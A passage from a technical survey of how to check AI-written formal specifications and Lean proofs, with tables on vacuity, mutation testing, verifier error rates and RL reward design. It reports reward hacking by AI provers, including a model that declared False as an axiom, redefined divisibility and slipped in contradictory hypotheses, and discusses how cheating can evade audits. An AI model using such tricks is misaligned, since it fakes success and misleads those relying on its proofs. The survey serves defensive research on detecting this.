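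For a second set of harder tasks, Ma and colleagues rejected 68 of 1,064 candidate specifications. Of these, 66 came from 22 tasks that failed under all three verifiers, mostly because the "fix" only renamed or moved code. A specification of what a function computes can't distinguish the old code from the new after such a change. The rejections therefore show the limits of this kind of specification and don't measure how often agents cheat.

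### Specifications that constrain too little

A specification can have consistent assumptions and still be nearly useless because its postcondition is too weak. Take a function that should return the larger of two numbers:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a > b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The postcondition also allows the method to return a + b + 1000 when both numbers are positive. But the method has no preconditions, `assume` statements or unreachable code, so smoke tests and contradiction warnings don't report a problem. Kupferman and Vardi's check doesn't report one either, because replacing either half of the postcondition with "false" would make verification fail.

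Mutation testing can detect this weakness. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the verifier on the changed version, called a mutant. If the mutant still passes, the specification may not constrain the part that changed. The table shows three mutants of `Max`, first with the postcondition above and then with the added requirement that m equals a or b.

| Change to the program | Weak postcondition | With "m equals a or b" added |
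|---|---|---|
| `a > b` becomes `a < b` | Fails | Fails |
| `m := a` becomes `m := a + 1` | Passes | Fails |
| `a > b` becomes `a >= b` | Passes | Passes |

The second mutant exposes the weak postcondition. The third passes under any correct specification, because it changes the choice only when a and b are equal, and then both choices give the same answer. Someone therefore has to inspect any mutant that survives. Ma and colleagues require most mutants, but not all, to fail. They also require the original buggy code to fail, which tests the specification against a mistake a programmer actually made.

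Mutating the program while keeping the specification fixed is closely related to vacuity detection, which *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes as mutating the formula and checking whether the system still satisfies it. Mutation can also reveal contradictory assumptions. Because the preconditions of `f` are impossible, the function could return any number and still satisfy its contract. When a mutant fails verification, the specification does not necessarily rule it out, because a verifier can also fail on correct code that is too hard for it to prove. A concrete input on which the mutant gives a forbidden answer confirms that the specification does rule it out.

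Dafny can find some unconstrained code without making any mutants, by listing the program statements that its proofs didn't use. In its developers' example, a binary search of a sorted list has no specification for its result, so Dafny proves only that the program never reads outside the list. Dafny lists the statements that return the answer as unused, because the proof would still succeed if they returned any other number.

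These methods test only the functions that the specification covers. Ma and colleagues measured how much this matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a bug report and the repository without the fix, and asked it to write a specification and code that satisfied it. Three language-model auditors then looked for faults, and the table shows how often at least two of them found each type of fault.

| Fault in the specification | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
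|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions exclude legitimate inputs | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Unsound axioms about existing code | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Buggy code can satisfy it | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Correct code can't satisfy it | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| It leaves out behavior that the fix requires | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |

The case in the first row is the closest to an added hypothesis, and it is rare. The model usually specified some functions properly and omitted others. Mutating the functions it had specified would not reveal the omission, so someone has to compare the specification with the original request. These figures come from one model and from auditors that can be wrong, but the model's coding results fit this explanation. It resolved about 85% of the bugs whether or not it wrote its own specification, and about 95% when Ma and colleagues gave it a correct one.

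## Combining the checks into an acceptance rule and a training reward

A checker that occasionally makes mistakes may be good enough for a referee reviewing one theorem, but it is much less useful against a prover that submits thousands of attempts. Suppose the checker accepts one in a thousand bad attempts, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of n bad attempts is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

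| Bad attempts | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

If the requested statement is false, every attempt is bad, so any acceptance must be a mistake.

The calculation assumes independence, which makes it too optimistic about a prover that learns. If a checker always misses a particular trick, a prover that has learned the trick passes every time, while extra attempts don't help a prover that never tries it.

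*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* reports counts for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems. The initial check accepted any proof that compiled and did not contain `sorry`. An axiom audit then removed the proofs that depended on `sorryAx`.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Depended on `sorryAx` | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
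| Separate samples | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Separate samples | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With separate samples, quadrupling the attempts added four false solutions and only one genuine one. These are single runs, and the paper does not attribute the false solutions to the search procedure. But a lab that reported the unaudited figures would have overstated its results more as it used more compute.

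### How training amplifies an accepted error

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program rewards the ones it accepts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method called GRPO, which scores each attempt against others at the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

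Suppose a prover makes 16 attempts at a theorem it can't prove, and the checker wrongly accepts one that adds contradictory hypotheses. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so GRPO gives the bad attempt a score of about +3.9. On an easier theorem where 8 of 16 honest attempts succeed, each success scores only +1. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, which is sensible only if those successes are genuine.

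Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accepted errors gain on correct answers. Their formula is easiest to follow in a toy case where a model chooses between correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, and can adjust the probability of each separately. If the first two have probabilities G and H, the logarithm of H/G changes at the rate

(1 − G − H)(H − G).

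Accepted errors therefore become more common only if they already outnumber correct answers. A false theorem has no correct answers, so training can reinforce only accepted errors. But a real network can't adjust the probability of each answer separately. Practice at writing Lean that compiles may help it produce accepted errors as well as correct proofs, so the errors can also become more common even if they start out rare.

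Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can distinguish progress from cheating using the training record alone, because the checker gives the same verdicts whether or not the answers it accepts are correct. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as an expert's audit of some accepted answers.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) gives the clearest example in Lean. Around the 80th step of training, the pass rate jumped. The reward required the file to compile and the target theorem to keep its original text, but the model could write almost anything around the theorem. The team found nine kinds of cheating, including declaring `False` as an axiom and redefining divisibility so that every number divides every other. Another used a `variable` line to add a contradictory hypothesis to the theorem without changing its text.

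The team corrected the reward, resumed training from step 80, and compared the two models on 1,024 training problems.

| Requirement | Original reward, step 100 | Corrected reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The stricter check also finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

By the stricter check, about 71% of the proofs that satisfied the original reward were fake. Correcting the reward lowered the apparent success rate but produced many more genuine proofs. The LongCat team doesn't say how often each kind of cheating occurred, so the share that used added premises is unknown.

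### Measured error rates

Mei and Douglas measured how well methods judge whether a Lean statement matches its source. Their own method combines language-model judges with a numerical test and a vacuity check, and any failure blocks acceptance. Their main measure is the accepted-error rate, the share of accepted statements that are incorrect. The table gives this rate, followed in brackets by the share of correct statements that each method flagged.

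| Method | Their NIST handbook project | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% (45.1%) | 1.9% (38.4%) | 9.2% (14.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% (17.6%) | 4.4% (11.4%) | 14.8% (8.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% (12.1%) | 9.2% (3.3%) | 21.4% (0.6%) |

The combined checks let through the fewest errors on all three datasets but rejected far more good statements, including nearly half of those in the handbook project. Judging 16 statements at once also made the judges less reliable. GPT-5.5's accepted-error rate on the handbook project rose from 15.7% to 22.2%.

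The share of accepted statements that are wrong depends on how many of the submissions were wrong. In the handbook project, 289 of the 471 statements were incorrect. The combined checks accepted 5 of the incorrect ones (1.7%) and about 55% of the correct ones. If 990 of 1,000 submissions were incorrect, the same rates would let through about 17 incorrect statements and 5 or 6 correct ones, so roughly three-quarters of the accepted statements would be wrong. A prover making hundreds of attempts at a problem too hard for it is in this situation. The datasets also consist largely of ordinary mistakes and deliberate alterations. A model trained to pass these particular checks could get more incorrect statements accepted.

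Of the vacuity check's 39 flags on outside datasets, 21 were the false alarms described earlier. The numerical test was far more precise, with no false alarms among 76 flags on Beyond Compilation. In one case it caught a false claim that every language-model judge had passed because it faithfully translated a source that was itself wrong. The claim was that for any suitable function f there is a constant C such that, for every m and every z in the unit disk, a certain expression is at most C|z|ᵐ⁺¹. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the expression equals |z|, so the claim requires |z| ≤ C|z|², or C ≥ 1/|z| for nonzero z, which no constant satisfies as z approaches 0.

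ProofGate, the audit by Yang and colleagues, applies four checks to finished proofs: an axiom list, a search for banned tactics, a search for counterexamples using the statement's negation, and a score for how well the Lean matches the English. The axiom results were reassuring, as described earlier, but the last check flagged 15.2% of the miniF2F test problems in DeepSeek's release as mismatched, within 1.2 percentage points of the rate that experts found in another project. The score may still have flagged different problems than the experts did, and a score based on similar wording could easily miss a reversed inequality. The audit also found that Goedel-Prover-V2's "released proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of proofs.

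### Errors planted on purpose

The agents in Pan, Yuan and colleagues' *Algebraic World Model* (2026) explore an unfamiliar computer game, write down its rules in Lean, and prove that certain levels can't be won within a given number of moves. To test their checks, the researchers planted known errors in the proofs, rules and theorem statements and recorded which ones the checks caught.

| Planted error | Caught |
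|---|---|
| Invalid data supporting a proof | 12 of 12 |
| Mismatch between the Python and Lean versions of the game | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model of the game | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal, or wrong version of the model | 0 of 6 |

Lean accepted the six vacuous theorems, but a separate audit of the statements caught them. Neither Lean nor the audit could detect a wrong rule, because a proof can be valid even if it is about the wrong game.

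The same fault also appeared without anyone planting it. One agent proved that winning a level costs at least 20, when the true minimum is 19. It had built a narrowing assumption into its definition of the rules by leaving out a move in which a block picks up fuel by growing over it. Playing the game exposed the omission.

Pan and colleagues also found that listing the rules a proof used is an easy way to help a reviewer. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a model with one wrong rule and asked it to find a move where the model and the game gave different results. On one level, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without the list, 29 with it, and 30 when the researchers named the wrong rule. On a harder level, the list raised successes only from 1 to 3 of 21 runs.

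### An acceptance rule

The fast, decisive checks are best run first and the slow ones that require judgment last, so that people spend time only on submissions that pass the earlier checks.

| Step | Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | Who decides a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the statement and definitions with a trusted version, using comparator | Added hypotheses, altered definitions | Mistakes in the trusted version | Someone must write the statement | Program rejects; only the requester can amend the statement |
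| 2 | List the axioms and replay the proof in several kernels | `sorry`, unexpected axioms, most checker bugs | Every hypothesis | Little, except for huge proofs | Program rejects |
| 3 | Search for `False` from the hypotheses | Contradictions the provers can derive | Deep contradictions, narrowing | As much computing as the referee allows | Program rejects the final theorem; a person reviews lemmas |
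| 4 | Goal-independence test | Contradictions the submitted proof uses directly | Contradictions used in an intermediate step | One compilation | Person |
| 5 | Apply the theorem to a typical case | Vacuity, and hypotheses that exclude ordinary cases | Narrowing elsewhere | Work for the author | Person judges whether the case is typical |
| 6 | Have a language model compare each hypothesis and definition with the source | Many narrowing and question-begging hypotheses | Subtle contradictions, errors in the source | Moderate | Person |
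| 7 | Have an expert read the statement, hypotheses and definitions | Wrong or weakened claims | Whatever the expert overlooks | High | The expert, with the requester |

A theorem should pass only if no flag remains open. Without a trusted statement, step 1 is unavailable, and steps 6 and 7 have to make up for it. Mei and Douglas let an expert, but no agent, override a failed check, for instance when the source contains a misprint.

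Adding checks helps most when they fail on different submissions. Two checks that each miss 5% of bad theorems will together miss 0.25% if their misses are independent, but still 5% if they miss the same ones. *M2F* (2026) requires a human expert to approve statements because models that review other models' work can make the same mistakes. The experts made no corrections to the textbook statements used in M2F's proof evaluation, whereas the model judge that Meek and colleagues used rejected a quarter of the M2F statements it reviewed. The two reviews may have covered different statements, and the judge also made mistakes. Even so, a review that finds nothing to correct in a textbook's worth of machine translations is worth rechecking.

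The result should also show which part of the verdict depends on a model's judgment. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, which keeps its mechanical proof audit separate from its model's judgment of faithfulness. A mistake by the model can then mislabel a statement, but it can't turn an unproved result into a proved one. *AIProver* (2026) has a good checklist that forbids new axioms and any helper-lemma hypothesis that isn't in the source proof. But the agent that wrote the proof is also the one that declares that the checks pass, so a referee would need to repeat them.

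### Data, rewards and published results

When the theorems are training data, a program can discard any that are flagged. Losing a third of the good statements is often acceptable, and a few bad ones do limited harm. Filtering only by whether a prover can prove a statement isn't enough. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) estimates that only about 43% of the statements its system proved were faithful to the original problem, based on one person's review of 45 examples. For a problem whose answer is 129, one Lean statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129.

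A reward has to run automatically on every attempt, and the prover adapts to the reward's mistakes. The statement should therefore come from outside the prover, and steps 1 and 2 should run on every attempt. Step 3 can run once per statement before training starts. The goal-independence test works poorly as a reward because a single harmless-looking line defeats it, so it is better used as an occasional audit whose result never affects training.

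For a published result, the referee should run every step and have an expert read the statement, because a false acceptance may mislead everyone who relies on the theorem, while a false alarm only takes up someone's afternoon.

### Can a prover game a formal reward?

*FormalRewardBench*, by Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, calls the verdicts of proof assistants "perfectly accurate" and free of the reward hacking that affects learned judges. Its experiment shows why researchers prefer Lean to a learned judge. The experiment gave models pairs of proofs, one correct and one wrong, in both orders. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the correct proof both times for 59.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which is trained to write proofs, scored 9.4%.

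Critics reply that proof assistants can fail when someone deliberately tries to break them, for example with redefined notation or malicious code. After DeepSeek's model exploited the `apply?` bug, the Lean user GasStationManager argued in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) that a prover with enough attempts will find any flaw that helps it pass. Developers would then have to keep fixing flaws throughout training, and nobody would be notified when the prover exploited a new one.

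Rute answered that the trusted part of the system can be very small. If a program replays the proof in the kernel, compares the theorem statements and checks the axioms, little remains to attack. He suggested a fast checker for training and a stricter one for published results. Developers could also use the stricter one occasionally to test the fast one.

Later evidence mostly supports Rute when a trusted person has fixed the statement. None of the LongCat model's nine tricks needed a kernel bug, and comparator's checks should catch all of them. Some risk remains, since the false Collatz proof of July 2026 worked even under comparator. But better checkers don't help if the trusted statement is vacuous, or if the prover writes the statement. In the second case, part of the reward has to depend on whether the statement is faithful, which a model usually judges.

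Two experiments on whether a stricter judge can close this gap had mixed results. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but learned to list the answer for each train instead, which the original check accepted. Requiring the answer to work on logically equivalent versions of the task eliminated this shortcut in controlled training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced a weak language-model judge with a stronger one, which agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time. Hacking fell, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the newly credited points throughout training.

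This is likely because the first experiment's new check tested the property the researchers wanted, whereas the second experiment still relied on a model's opinion. Statement comparison also tests the wanted property, but judging whether a new hypothesis is a fair reading of a textbook is closer to relying on a model's opinion.

### Checks inside the reward in 2026

Recent papers differ in how much they check before giving a reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's verdict on the whole proof and on each step, and counts every step after the first error as a failure. The step verdicts give the model more to learn from but don't test the hypotheses. The LongCat team's corrected reward compares the structure of the submitted file with the original problem. When the model also translates problems into Lean, two other language models vote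 on whether the translation is faithful.

*JURY-RL* (2026) also places a consistency checker between the translation and the reward. In a test, the checker's precision was 87.7%, so about one in eight of the translations it accepted were wrong. These can still produce a false reward if a proof succeeds. The paper points out that a failed translation earns no reward and so can't reinforce a wrong answer, but this doesn't apply to wrong translations that the checker accepts.

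Some rewards target empty statements directly. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) rejects any reasoning step that repeats an earlier conclusion, restates its own premises or is a tautology. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write program specifications, uses a judge to detect tautologies. The judge rejected about 8% of attempts during training, but those attempts still earned 0.1 because the reward rises in stages so that the model can learn from partial success. Training will therefore favor a tautology if every other attempt in its group earns less.

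Huang and colleagues have the most useful idea for detecting vacuity and narrowing together. They give no reward to a specification with an `assume` statement, an impossible precondition or a postcondition that is always true. They then run the program on sample inputs, change its outputs to wrong ones, and count how many of these wrong results the specification rules out. For a method that returns the largest entry of a list, or −1 if the list is empty, they use four wrong results:

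| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | "Nonempty list; result at least every entry" | "If nonempty, result is an entry and at least every entry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 14 | Allowed | Ruled out |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 100 | Allowed | Ruled out |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 5 | 3 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Allowed | Allowed |

The specifications score 1/4 and 3/4, although both pass the verifier. A specification with an impossible precondition would score 0, because no input meets the precondition and so every output is allowed. One with a narrow precondition loses points for each input it excludes. A Lean project could list cases that a theorem must cover and score the theorem similarly. With the list 7, 39, 40 and 1,000, Variant C would score 2/4.

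### The danger of penalizing only what the checks catch

GasStationManager suggested adding "canaries" to the training set, meaning theorems known to be false. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker must be faulty. But if developers discard every model that a canary exposes, they may be left with models that cheat only where there are no canaries. Rute added that a language model may not attempt an obviously false theorem, so the canaries would have to be plausible.

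Penalizing cheating can lower its measured rate even while the true rate rises, and the model doesn't have to intend this. Suppose it has two ways to cheat, and the checks always catch the first and never catch the second. The penalty makes the first less common, so the measured rate falls. The second still earns full reward, and it can increase by more than the first decreases.

The size of the penalty also matters. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers a check that uses few resources and runs on every attempt, and a more demanding one that can audit only some. In the earlier example, the only one of 16 attempts to pass was a bad one, and it scored +3.9. If an audit changes its reward from 1 to 0, all 16 rewards are equal, and training neither encourages nor discourages the attempt. If the audit changes the reward to −1, the attempt scores −3.9, and training discourages it as strongly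 as it would have encouraged it. In experiments on coding problems, giving caught cheats −1 and aiming audits at problems that few attempts passed suppressed cheating with half as many audits. When caught cheats earned 0, choosing those problems was no better than choosing at random.

For Lean, this suggests auditing theorems on which only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. But some audits should still be random, because a prover that has learned a reliable trick will pass most attempts, just as it would on an easy problem. It also helps to keep at least one good test out of training, so that developers can measure cheating with a test the model hasn't adapted to.

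### Rewarding reports of a flawed statement

If a prover gets no reward for reporting that a theorem is false, it has an incentive to fake a proof instead. The LongCat team's proof-search prompt instructs the model to answer "UNPROVABLE" if it confirms that the target is wrong, and forbids false helper lemmas that would produce a contradiction. These instructions are sensible, but if the answer alone earned a reward, a prover could use it to avoid hard theorems.

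It is safer to reward evidence that Lean can check. A proof of the requested theorem, a proof of its negation and a proof of `False` from its hypotheses could all earn full reward, since the last two show that the statement needs repair. An unsupported claim that the theorem is unprovable could earn no reward but still prompt a person to look at the statement.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a model to find counterexamples to false statements. One version of its reward gives up to 0.25 for satisfying the hypotheses, 0.65 for making the conclusion false and 0.10 for correct formatting. By this formula, a true counterexample scores 1, but an example that violates every hypothesis can still score 0.75. For the claim "if n is less than 40, then n² + n + 41 is prime", a prover could receive 0.75 for answering n = 40, which is not a counterexample because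 it violates the hypothesis. A final reward for reporting flaws should therefore require all the conditions at once.

For flaws that Lean can't check, such as a narrowing hypothesis, GasStationManager proposed training a second model to estimate the probability that a proof is valid. A proper scoring rule gives this model the highest average reward when it reports the probability it actually assigns. One such rule sets the penalty to the square of the error. If a proof has a 70% chance of being valid, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30.

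Scoring the reports still requires finding out which proofs were valid. GasStationManager tried the basic task in May 2025 with OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Both models identified the faulty `apply?` step in DeepSeek's proof, but they also rejected a valid proof because they couldn't follow its tactics.
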